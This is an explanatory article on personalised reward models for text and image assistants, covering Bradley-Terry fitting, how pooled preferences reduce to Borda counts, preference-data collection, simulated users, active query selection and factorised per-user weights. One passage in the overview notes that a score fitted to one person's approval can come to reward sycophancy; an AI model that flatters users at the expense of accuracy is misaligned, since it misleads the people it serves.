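# Personalised Reward Models for Multimodal Assistants: Learning and Updating Individual Users' Preferences

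## What a personalised reward model is and why a shared one falls short

A reward model is a learned function that gives an AI system's output a numerical score for how much people would prefer it to other outputs. Developers of chat assistants and image generators rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer or a pleasing picture. Almost anyone can say which of two they prefer, so developers collect many of these preferences and fit the function to them. They then use the function to judge outputs, because having people judge every one would be too slow and expensive.

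Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's choices combined. This shared model gives an answer the same score whoever asked the question. A personalised reward model also takes information about the user as input, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. A multimodal assistant has more preferences to learn, because it works in several modalities (kinds of input or output, such as text, images, audio and video), and a person's taste in prose may reveal little about their taste in pictures.

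### From choices to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. To get from pairs to scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by two statisticians. Under this assumption the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

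Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting r until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, or, equivalently, minimising this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the output the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this, accurately, as logistic regression on reward differences.

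For a text assistant, y is a written answer. Images can enter in two places. When the system draws pictures, y is the picture and x the caption, and the formula stands as it is; Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, fit it to pairs of generated images. When the user sends a photograph and asks about it, the photograph v joins the prompt, as in the version that Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, use:

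loss = −log σ(r(v, x, y⁺) − r(v, x, y⁻))

The function r is typically a converted language model or, where images are involved, a converted vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Li and colleagues started from the vision-language model InternVL2-8B and replaced its last layer, which produces words, with one that produces a single number. They tested the result by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen output gets the higher score, where chance is 50%. A developer can also skip the fitting and prompt a language or vision-language model to choose the better of two outputs. Such a model judge is convenient, but its choices substitute for human ones and need to be checked against them.

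The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change any probability. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this constant can also differ between types of user. A score of 3 for one user and 1 for another is therefore no evidence that the first is better served.

Personalising the model changes the formula by one symbol. In the notation r(x, y | u), u stands for whatever information the developer has about the user, and the loss becomes

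loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺ | u) − r(x, y⁻ | u))

which is, apart from the letters, the form that Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, give for text. The information can be the user's past choices themselves, a written profile of likes and dislikes, or user weights, a short list of numbers saying how much each shared dimension matters to that person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, an early method of this kind, infers a hidden variable for each user and makes the reward depend on it.

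### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, in which the assistant produces n candidate outputs for a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. This leaves the generator unchanged, but each answer takes roughly n times as much compute to produce.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for language models, the developer has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. One version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the spread of the scores, and raises or lowers each answer's probability accordingly. Bai and colleagues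 list several applications of GRPO to image generators.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. Shirali and colleagues set out the derivation. The penalised problem in RLHF has a known solution: the best generator π gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Solve that for the reward, and a gap between two scores becomes a gap between two log-ratios of probabilities:

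r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)]

Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry loss lets the developer train the generator directly from preference pairs. The reward is still there, implicit in how far the generator has moved from its starting point, so any problem caused by pooling people's choices also affects DPO.

### Sixty people in a hundred

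Take one prompt and two answers. Of all users, 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, and every one of them is sure. A shared reward model has a single gap to fit, d = r(x, A) − r(x, B), and the best fit minimises

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(d) = 0.6, and hence d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. The model correctly predicts that a random user will pick A 60% of the time. But because A has the higher score, it comes first for everyone, which is wrong for the other 40% of users. Collecting more pairs does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the 0.405 gap more precise. *Differential Voting* (2026) states as a general proposition that, for a fixed pair in a fixed context, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives the higher score to the option the majority prefers.

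Now imagine a different population, in which every user wavers and picks A six times in ten. The pooled choices look the same and the fitted gap is again 0.405. But here ranking A first for everyone is the best anybody could do. What separates the two populations is a record of who chose what, and this is really the whole case for keeping users' identities attached to their preference pairs. With that record, r(x, A | u) − r(x, B | u) can be positive for the 60% and negative for the 40%. (For people who never waver the fitted gap would grow without limit, so developers add a penalty on large values.)

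Training the assistant on the score also magnifies the error. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equal probability. By the formula above, training with β = 1 produces a model that answers A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model answers A 98% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn of this magnification of small gaps in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats these methods as voting rules. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the limiting case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. With 51% of labellers on one side and no penalty for drift, the trained model gives the majority's answer every time.

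Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, under which a model's answers match the proportions of people's preferences. This is sensible if the aim is to reflect a population, but it does little for the individual. If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a model that picks at random in those proportions gives a user the answer they prefer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, compared with 60% if it always answered A.

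A shared reward model loses more accuracy the more its users disagree. Bai and colleagues measured this loss for images, using 631 real users of Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of choices between generated pictures, and testing on 50 held-out pairs per user. Among users with 31 to 60 pairs to learn from, a model with one set of weights for everybody reached a pairwise accuracy of 69.3%, while their full method, with weights for each user, reached 77.1%. The common weights still did much better than chance because people agree a good deal about pictures, so a personalised model that discarded these shared preferences would be a poor one.

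### Pooling as an election

With more than two outputs, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled preferences ranks them by Borda count rather than by simple majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for preferences that depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing. In this setting, an output's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

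Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank outputs by Borda count, which is an output's actual win rate averaged over the alternatives. At the best fit, slightly raising or lowering an output's score cannot reduce the loss. This holds exactly when the output's predicted average win rate equals its Borda count. Since the predicted win rate rises with the score, outputs with higher scores must have higher Borda counts. Shirali and colleagues proved the same for the reward implicit in DPO.

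A Borda count can disadvantage minorities because it reflects how often people prefer an output, but only weakly reflects how much the output matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

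Shirali and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar case, in which users compare two answers. Every user values the first answer at 0.5. Nine in ten slightly prefer the second, valuing it at 1, but the tenth finds it offensive and values it at −10. The first answer has the higher average value (0.5 against −0.1), but the second has the higher Borda count (0.53 against 0.47).

Large minorities can also lose out to an output that nobody strongly prefers. In another of their constructed examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third mildly prefer medium length. Medium wins the Borda count, though long and short summaries both have a higher average value. A reward model that took a user's group into account could favour the length that group prefers. They found the same pattern in real survey data, using a Pew Research Center question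 that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When they estimated the value of each reply for three political groups, the Borda winner ranked second or third in every group. A modest change in how often each option served as the alternative changed the winner. A reward model's ranking therefore depends partly on which outputs happened to be in the comparison data.

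The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every output, whereas a real reward model is a neural network that generalises from a few comparisons to outputs it was never fitted on. Pooling is also sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled ranking agrees with the ranking by average value if the hidden differences amount to noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every output. They add that playing down extreme preferences can be good, since catering to whoever feels most strongly is also dangerous.

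A better pooling rule would only partly fix the shared model. Siththaranjan and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues both proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites newer work by Hollender and Kraiczy in which a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss respects pairwise majorities, but in the 60/40 case that still means ranking A first. Any pooling rule has to return one ranking for everyone, which an assistant that answers people one at a time often doesn't need.

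A personalised reward model is often preferable to a shared one, but not always. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single standard may be better than catering to individuals on matters such as truth and safety. Adding the user u to the formula also doesn't remove all hidden context, because the same person may judge by different standards on different days or for different tasks. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a text dataset where human raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model fitted to the mixture preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 4% for a model fitted to the harmlessness pairs alone. Identifying the rater would not have fixed this, because the missing input was whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

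### Three things called personalisation

Researchers working on multimodal assistants use "personalisation" for at least three abilities, and a paper with the word in its title may have nothing to do with rewards.

Much of the work on personalising vision-language models teaches the assistant to recognise particular people and objects, such as Bob's dog or the user's own blue cup. MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, two early systems, trained a small set of parameters for each person or object. Hong, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *TAMEing the Open-World Personalization*, built an assistant that learns new ones during conversation, without the user registering them by hand. According to *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), existing benchmarks also mainly test identifying a user's people and objects, recognising their state in a picture,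 or retrieving facts about them.

Recognition is not a reward problem. Either the dog is Bob's or it isn't, and nobody's taste comes into it.

An assistant has to act on stated preferences such as "keep it short" or "no seafood", but a person or a model still has to judge how well an output satisfies them and what to give up when brevity conflicts with completeness. That judgement is a score for one user, so it belongs to reward modelling. *MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for vision-language models, tests preference-following separately from recognition, using questions about images whose answers depend on a user's likes and dislikes. It describes such questions as especially underexplored.

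The third ability is inferring preferences the user never stated from the answers they chose, the pictures they kept or the replies they rewrote. The Bradley-Terry model is mostly used here, where the evidence is indirect. In practice the two reward problems overlap, because people state some of what they want and show the rest through their behaviour, and the two occasionally conflict.

Building and using a personalised reward model takes seven steps. The developer has to collect feedback from individual users, represent each user in a form the reward model can take as input, fit the model, and update it as feedback accumulates or the user changes. The developer can then apply the score to the assistant's outputs, test whether it predicts each user's choices rather than the average user's, and limit what it may reward. Limits are needed because a score fitted to one person's approval can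 easily come to reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when this makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse.

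## Collecting preference data from individual users

Every term in a personalised reward model's loss depends on the user, u, so the developer needs to know who made each choice and have enough choices from each person to learn their preferences. The developer therefore has to decide what to ask users, which users to ask, how often to ask them, and which outputs to show them next. Later methods can't make up for gaps in this data. For example, if a user has only compared landscapes, the developer won't know much about their taste in portraits.

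### What to ask for

A choice between two outputs takes one click. It carries at most one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer, and leaves out how strongly the user felt. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected such choices through a web app. The user writes a caption, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the losing image with a new one, and the process repeats until the user changes the caption. In a pilot, the team also tried four images without ties and two images without ties. Two images with a tie button gave the best engagement and the most agreement between raters. Because the winner stays on screen, consecutive pairs share an image, so ten clicks on one caption provide less varied evidence than ten fresh pairs.

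Ranking several items gives more information per screen than choosing between two. Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, had people rank four images at a time for a dataset called PIGBench. Four images can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ranking carries up to 4.6 bits. It also contains six preference pairs, though these are not independent, since a user who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. Ranking four pictures takes a few seconds, but ranking four essays or songs means reading or listening to all of them first. Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation*, asked for less than a full ranking when collecting data for PASTA, an agent that refines a picture over five turns. Each turn shows 16 images in four columns and the user picks a column, which gives three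 preference pairs between columns with one click. Users were told to judge each column by its best image, so their choice doesn't identify which of the four images they liked.

Ratings also show how strongly a user prefers one output to another. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) showed images one at a time with a slider from bad to excellent. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" for text, and hid the underlying 1–100 score so that people would not fix on particular numbers. A developer can later turn two ratings by the same user into a preference pair. Comparing ratings across users is harder because people use sliders differently, so a 70 from a harsh rater may be higher praise than an 85 from a generous one.

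Comments are the only feedback here that includes reasons, but people often skip them. Nabati and colleagues let raters add a critique of up to 12 words at each turn, and most raters never wrote one. Asking once, at the start, works better. PRISM's participants each wrote two to five sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 of them for *PRISM-X*, and 92% agreed that their statement still described what they wanted.

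Editing an answer takes users more effort than any other form of feedback. When a user rewrites an answer, the old and new versions form a preference pair, and the difference between them indicates what was wrong. But people also fix mistakes that anyone would fix, such as a wrong date, and a developer who treats these corrections as signs of personal taste will misjudge the user's preferences.

Recording users' behaviour requires no extra effort from them. *ImageGem* (2025) uses records of people working with their own customised image generators, and *Tailored Visions* (2023) introduced PIP, a collection of prompts and pictures produced by users of a public website. However, behaviour is weak evidence of preference. Kirk and colleagues had each participant talk to four text models side by side, then rate them, rank them and say what they would pay for each. The model a participant rated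 highest was also the one they would pay most for 72.3% of the time. Explicit favourites matched the model a participant spoke to first, or wrote to most, only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants also found it more acceptable to be asked for their preferences, giving methods that rely on explicit judgements an average of 74.2 on a 100-point scale, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or demographics.

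Most of the cost of explicit feedback comes from paying people for the time they spend with the outputs. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, participants took 52 minutes on average, were paid £12 an hour, and made about 128 judgements each, which works out at roughly 8p per judgement. Once somebody has read four conversations, asking a second question about them adds little to the cost.

### Which people, and how many choices each

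Other people are poor judges of what a particular user wants. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues, whom they counted as experts, to guess which images Pick-a-Pic's users had chosen. The guessers scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing (chance is above 50% because the scoring gives half a point for some ties). They saw the caption but didn't know what picture its author had in mind. For this reason, Kirstain et al. recruited people who already wanted to make images, through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, instead of paying crowd workers.

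With paid raters, the developer can also control who takes part and how much each person does. PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries through the recruitment site Prolific and included groups matched to the British and American censuses. PASTA's human data came from about 100 contractors, who averaged some 70 five-turn sessions each.

With a fixed budget, collecting more choices from each person means recruiting fewer people. Recruiting many people helps in learning how tastes vary, whereas many choices per person are needed to learn one person's taste well and still keep some for testing. The averages in the table below are totals divided by the number of users.

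| Dataset | Source | Modality | Users | Feedback per user | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Kirstain and colleagues | Generated images | 4,375 in the training set | About 133 pairs, including ties | Real volunteers |
| PIP | *Tailored Visions* | Generated images | 3,115 | No comparisons; about 96 images the user made | Real website users |
| PASTA | Nabati and colleagues | Generated images, over five turns | About 100 | About 350 choices of one column in four | Real paid raters, plus over 30,000 simulated sessions |
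| PIGBench | Lee and colleagues | Generated images | 75 user records | 5 to 15 rankings of four, or 30 to 90 pairs | Real annotators |
| PAMELA | Maerten and colleagues | Generated images | About 200 | About 365 ratings | Real raters |
| PRISM | *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | Text | 1,500 | About 46 ratings, or up to 45 pairs | Real paid participants |

An average can mislead when a few users contribute most of the data. Bai and colleagues studied the Pick-a-Pic users with the most pairs, yet some of them had contributed only about 80 to 110. The thousands of other users must have contributed fewer still, so a typical user falls well below the average of 133 pairs.

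Papers also report different numbers of users for PASTA. Lee and colleagues list 5,143, about fifty times the number of raters that Nabati and colleagues report. Lee and colleagues also list four past choices per user, and a PASTA session has five turns, so they probably treated each session as a separate user, with four turns as history and the fifth as the test. This is a reasonable way to study adaptation within a session, but it can't show whether a person's tastes carry over from one session to the next.

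The table omits overlap, the number of people who judged the same output. In PAMELA, 15 people rated each image. Their average rating estimates how good the image is in general, and each person's difference from that average is a first estimate of their own taste. Pick-a-Pic has about two judgements per image, according to Maerten and colleagues, which is too few to separate general quality from individual taste this way.

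### Prompts that leave room for taste

Lee and colleagues found Pick-a-Pic weak for studying individual taste, even though it records who made each choice. Its creators wanted to capture what people generally like, and the two images in a pair often differ only subtly, so one user's choices don't stand out much from another's. Lee and colleagues also objected to PIP because it contains pictures that people made but none that they rejected, so it offers no evidence of dislikes.

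PIGBench was designed to capture differences in people's image preferences. It starts from short prompts that leave most of the picture unspecified, taken from PartiPrompts, a public list of test prompts for image generators. GPT-4o expanded each prompt into four concrete versions with different styles and content, and the image generator SDXL produced an image from each version. Sets with poor images and sets that seemed unlikely to divide people were then removed, leaving 100 sets across 12 categories. Each annotator received between 5 and 15 sets at random and ranked the four images in each by personal preference. The number of sets varied deliberately because a real assistant has more information about some users than others.

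Removing the prompts on which people would probably agree makes differences in taste easy to see, but it means PIGBench can't measure how often personalisation matters in ordinary use. Results on it will also tend to make personalised models look better than they would in ordinary use. Its annotators judged pictures for prompts they hadn't written, so they had no intention of their own to compare the pictures with. Maerten and colleagues add that about 400 images are too few for training a robust model.

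The criticism of Pick-a-Pic is fair, but the dataset does reflect individual taste. With a few dozen pairs per user to learn from, Bai and colleagues' per-user weights clearly beat shared weights on it. Lee and colleagues used only eight past choices per Pick-a-Pic user, which may be too few when the images differ subtly.

### Users made to order

One way to address the shortage of real users is to simulate them. In *PreferThinker*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created 80,000 simulated users for a dataset called PreferImg. They began with 15 visual elements that often appear in prompts on the image site Lexica and asked 100 people to pick the five that mattered most. The top five were art style, colour, detail, art medium and saturation. The team then collected 288 descriptive words for these elements.

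To create a user, the pipeline randomly samples values for the five elements, once as likes and once as dislikes. It adds these words to ordinary prompts, which an image generator turns into pictures the user is supposed to like or dislike. Two further images serve as the test pair. A quarter of the users received several profiles, because real people can have more than one taste. The pipeline produced 1.36 million images, or 17 per user.

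The pipeline labels an image "preferred" because its prompt contained the right words, without anyone looking at the images and choosing. If the generator ignored an instruction to mute the colours, the label is wrong and no user corrects it. The simulated users also never contradict themselves or get bored, and their tastes are limited to the 288 words. Since the pipeline draws the elements at random, its data can't show which tastes go together in real people, or whether somebody who likes muted colours in portraits also wants them in pictures of food.

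Reward models can perform very differently on simulated and real users. Xu and colleagues' model, which writes out a user's likes and dislikes before judging, picked the right image for 92% to 97% of simulated users but reached only 65.7% on choices by real Pick-a-Pic users. PickScore, a shared reward model from Kirstain and colleagues, scored higher on the real choices (67.9%) than on the simulated ones (48% to 57%), though it had the advantage of being trained on Pick-a-Pic. Xu and colleagues attribute these results to Pick-a-Pic's labels, which they say reflect general preferences, but the labels are choices that real people made. A simpler explanation is that real choices depend on picture quality and chance as well as taste, and that the simulation removed everything except taste.

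Giving a language model a real person's profile and asking it to play that person doesn't close the gap either. Kirk and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and PRISM's participants. Even when GPT-4o was given a participant's own conversations, it correctly identified that person's favourite of four models only 40.1% of the time.

Simulated data can still help when it supplements real data. Nabati and colleagues fitted simulated users to real choices and used them to generate over 30,000 extra sessions. In tests with human raters, PASTA did slightly worse than the untrained model when trained on the simulated sessions alone, better when trained on real sessions alone, and best when trained on both.

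### Choosing the next comparison

If users will answer only a few questions, the developer should choose those questions carefully. Active selection means picking the comparison whose answer would give the most information about that user's preferences.

Suppose an assistant has narrowed a new user down to two equally probable types. One picks a watercolour over a photograph 90% of the time, and the other picks the photograph 90% of the time. Asking the user to choose between a watercolour and a photograph of the same lighthouse is informative. If they pick the watercolour, the probability that they are the watercolour type rises from 50% to 90%. Asking them to choose between a good watercolour and one with a smeared lighthouse is uninformative, because both types pick the good one, say, 95% of the time, so the probability stays at 50% whichever one the user picks.

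The usual measure of this is the expected information gain:

gain = H(average of p over types) − average of H(p) over types

where p is the probability that a type picks the first option, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a choice in bits. The watercolour and the photograph give 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and the smeared lighthouse gives 0. Two nearly identical watercolours also give 0, even though nobody could predict the answer. A coin-flip choice looks like a good question only if the developer measures uncertainty about the answer and forgets to ask whether the types would answer differently.

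In a working assistant, a comparison is also the service the user gets, so an informative question can be an expensive one. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, studied this trade-off with text. In their set-up a tutor has six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. Each student asks 24 questions, sees two answers in different styles each time, picks one, and leaves for good. The cost of a question is its strong regret:

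regret = 2U(best) − U(first answer shown) − U(second answer shown)

U(best) is how much the best of the six answers is worth to that student. If U(best) is 0.9 and the tutor shows answers worth 0.9 and 0.5, the regret is 0.4. The second answer counts too, because the student has to read it.

The CODuel algorithm describes each student by user weights, with one number for each teaching style and one for how closely the student's choices follow a separate model's scores for how well each style suits the question.

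1. After each session, it fits a population model to all completed sessions. The model is a mixture of groups, each with typical weights and a spread around them, plus a very broad group for students unlike any seen so far. After n students, the broad group keeps a share of at least 20/(20 + n), so 180 students can bring it down to 10% but no lower.
2. A new student starts from this mixture. Every choice shifts probability towards the groups that predicted it and updates the estimated weights within each group.
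3. For every possible pair of styles, it computes

   cost = expected regret now + h × expected regret per question after the choice

   where h is the number of questions left in the session. It shows the pair with the lowest cost. Early on it will accept a worse pair if the answer should improve later ones. On the last question h is 0, and it shows the two styles it expects the student to like best.
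4. A gate compares the population model with a simple learner that knows only the current student's choices. The population model picks the pairs only if it has been better at predicting earlier students' choices, and never before eight sessions are complete.

Puech and colleagues measured how much of the avoidable regret from using random pairs each method removed. On three groups of new students asking about new topics, CODuel removed 48%, 44% and 46%, while the best competing method in each group removed 33%, 38% and 38%. A reference that used the best fixed weights for each student, chosen in hindsight, removed 81% to 85%, so there is still much room for improvement.

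The gain came mainly from the population model, which gave the system knowledge of how students tend to differ before a new one arrived. Removing it raised avoidable regret by 29% to 31% on the new students. Choosing questions by looking ahead in step 3 added very little. On the students used for development, it cut avoidable regret by just 0.5% compared with always showing the two styles that looked best, and the difference was not statistically significant.

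This may be partly a result of the design. The lookahead only counts what a choice reveals about which group a student belongs to, and there was little to gain from knowing this because a single broad group worked as well as several. The two styles that look best are also often the two whose order is most uncertain, so the plain rule already produces fairly good questions. The result could differ in a short quiz before the assistant starts work, where showing a bad answer does almost no harm. It could also differ with human students, since every student in the experiment was a language model playing a role. In the human check, two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons.

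### How the data goes wrong

People give inconsistent answers. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate and rank the same four conversations in one sitting, and the highest-rated model was also the top-ranked one in only 68.8% of cases. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so the two methods put about 78% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. A reward model fitted to someone's ratings and tested on their rankings is unlikely to do much better. Developers can estimate each person's consistency by repeating a few comparisons later with the order swapped. The repeats use up questions that could have covered new outputs, but without them developers can't tell whether a model's errors come from the model or from the user.

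A preference for higher-quality images can be mistaken for personal taste. Pick-a-Pic's images came from several generators with different settings, and users tended to agree on which were better. They usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and favoured images made with a high guidance scale, a setting that controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. A choice between a good generator and a bad one therefore reveals little about a user's own taste. Worse, if one user happens to see many such pairs, a personalised model may treat a preference that everybody shares as particular to that user. Using the same generator and settings for both images removes much of the problem, and PIGBench's images all came from SDXL.

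Length causes a similar problem in text. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, every extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. PRISM had instructed its models to stay under 50 words, partly for this reason. The limit helps, but it also hides a real difference between users, since some people want long answers.

The people who supply preference data may differ from those who later use the assistant. Pick-a-Pic attracted people who follow image generation on social media. PRISM's participants all spoke English, and most were White and Western. People's experience with language models can also change after they supply data. Among the 530 participants who returned for Kirk and colleagues' study, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% in 2023 to 2.1% two years later.

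CODuel performed worse with unfamiliar users. It removed 54% of avoidable regret when only the topics were new, and 6 to 10 percentage points less when the student profiles were new as well. A population model can also make results worse. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, CODuel without its gate had 13% more avoidable regret than a learner that treated each user separately. With the gate, the two had about the same avoidable regret.

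## Giving each user weights over shared dimensions

A few dozen choices are not enough to train a separate reward model for each user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for simulated users of a text assistant, separate models needed about 25 times as much data per user as a model that shared most of its parts across users.

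Factorised reward models share nearly everything. One model, fitted to everyone's choices, scores each output on k dimensions, and only the k user weights belong to the individual:

r_u(c, x) = λ_u · s(c, x) = λ_u,1 s_1(c, x) + … + λ_u,k s_k(c, x)

Here c is the prompt and x the output (the usual letters in work on images), s(c, x) is the output's list of scores, and λ_u is the user's list of weights. The Bradley-Terry probability that user u picks A over B is then

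P(A over B | u) = σ(λ_u · Δ), where Δ = s(c, A) − s(c, B)

Once the scores exist, fitting λ_u is ordinary logistic regression with k inputs, which takes a fraction of a second. The hard part is finding k dimensions on which people's tastes differ.

### Building the dimensions for images

Bai and colleagues' method for generated images, PAT ("Personalize at Test Time"), has six steps and starts from descriptions of pictures.

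1. **Label the images.** They took 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images from users who had made few choices. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, marked each image yes or no on about 512 visual attributes. The attributes came from an existing list with 21 categories, such as art style, colour palette, composition and mood.
2. **Compress the labels.** Fitting 512 weights to a few dozen choices would mostly fit noise. They therefore trained an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder squeezes the 512 labels into k numbers and a decoder reconstructs the labels from them. To make the reconstruction work, the k numbers have to capture which attributes tend to occur together. The main version uses k = 50, and the decoder has no further role after training.
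3. **Train scoring heads.** A small network then learns to produce the 50 scores directly from a caption and an image. SigLIP, a ready-made image-text encoder that stays frozen throughout, turns the two into 2,304 numbers, and the small network turns those into 50 scores. It learns from about 36,000 preference pairs with a two-part loss. One part raises the chosen image's score on every dimension. The other takes, for each dimension, the third of pairs that differ most in the autoencoder's value, and trains the head to put those two images in the autoencoder's order.
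4. **Fit each user's weights.** The weights λ_u are those that make the user's recorded choices most probable, minus a penalty γ‖λ_u‖² that discourages large values.
5. **Split the weights.** PAT writes λ_u = G + b_u, where G is common to everyone and b_u is the user's own deviation from it. The penalty now applies only to b_u, so a user with little data stays close to G.
6. **Alternate.** With the heads fixed, PAT fits the weights. With the weights fixed, it adjusts the heads so that everyone's choices become more probable. It then repeats both.

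The two-part loss in step 3 trains every head to favour chosen images, so each of the 50 scores mixes a visual quality with general appeal. This probably helps prediction, but it makes the weights harder to interpret. A large weight on a "muted colour" dimension could partly mean that the user likes what most people like.

### Two choices, worked through

Suppose there are two dimensions, warm colour and detail, and G = (0, 1), meaning that people on average like detail and don't care about warmth. One user twice picks an image that is warmer but less detailed than the alternative, with Δ = (+1, −0.5) each time. Under G the score gap is −0.5, so the predicted probability of each choice was σ(−0.5) = 0.38.

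The gradient of log σ(λ_u · Δ) is (1 − σ(λ_u · Δ)) Δ. Each choice therefore pushes the weights in the direction of Δ, and a surprising choice pushes harder than an expected one. One gradient step of size 1 on the two choices gives

b_u = 2 × (1 − 0.378) × (1, −0.5) = (1.245, −0.622)

λ_u = (0, 1) + (1.245, −0.622) = (1.245, 0.378)

The penalty has no effect yet because b_u started at zero. The probability of the user's choice has risen from 0.38 to σ(1.056) = 0.74. In a new pair with Δ = (−0.5, +1), the first image is less warm and more detailed than the second. G alone gives the first image a probability of 0.73. With the user's own weights, this falls to 0.44, so the second image becomes the predicted winner.

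The weight on detail has dropped by more than half, even though the user may have nothing against detail. Both choices traded warmth against detail, so we can't tell whether the user loves warm colours or dislikes fussy pictures. How far the weights move depends on the penalty. If fitting continues until the weights settle, a weak penalty of γ = 0.03 gives (2.43, −0.22), which implies that the user dislikes detail, and the probability for the new pair falls to 0.19. With γ = 0.3, the weights settle at (1.04, 0.48) and the probability at 0.49. Comparing two equally warm images that differ only in detail would be far more informative than adjusting γ.

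### How well PAT predicts real users

Bai and colleagues split the pairs from their 631 Pick-a-Pic users into training and test sets in three ways. With 50 dimensions, the pairwise accuracy averaged over the three splits was as follows.

| User weights | Scoring heads frozen | Scoring heads trained in alternation |
|---|---|---|
| G + b_u, fitted together | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| Fitted separately for each user | 74.0% | 76.7% |
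| One set for everyone | 65.9% | 69.5% |

Giving users their own weights added the most, 7 to 9 points. Training the heads as well added another 2.5 to 3.7 points. The split into G and b_u added only about half a point, though the version without it also pulled each user's weights towards a common set and so kept much of the benefit. The split made no difference for users with 11 to 20 training pairs, although one would expect it to help most where data is scarcest.

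The exact choice of dimensions had only a modest effect on accuracy. Accuracy was already 75.3% with 20 dimensions, and increasing the number from 50 to 100 did not improve it. Replacing the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard method that compresses data using only weighted sums, lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

These were Pick-a-Pic's most active users, and 390 of them had more than 60 pairs left for training after the test pairs were removed. Even users in the smallest group had at least 11. Data from all of these users also helped train the scoring heads, so the experiment doesn't cover new users.

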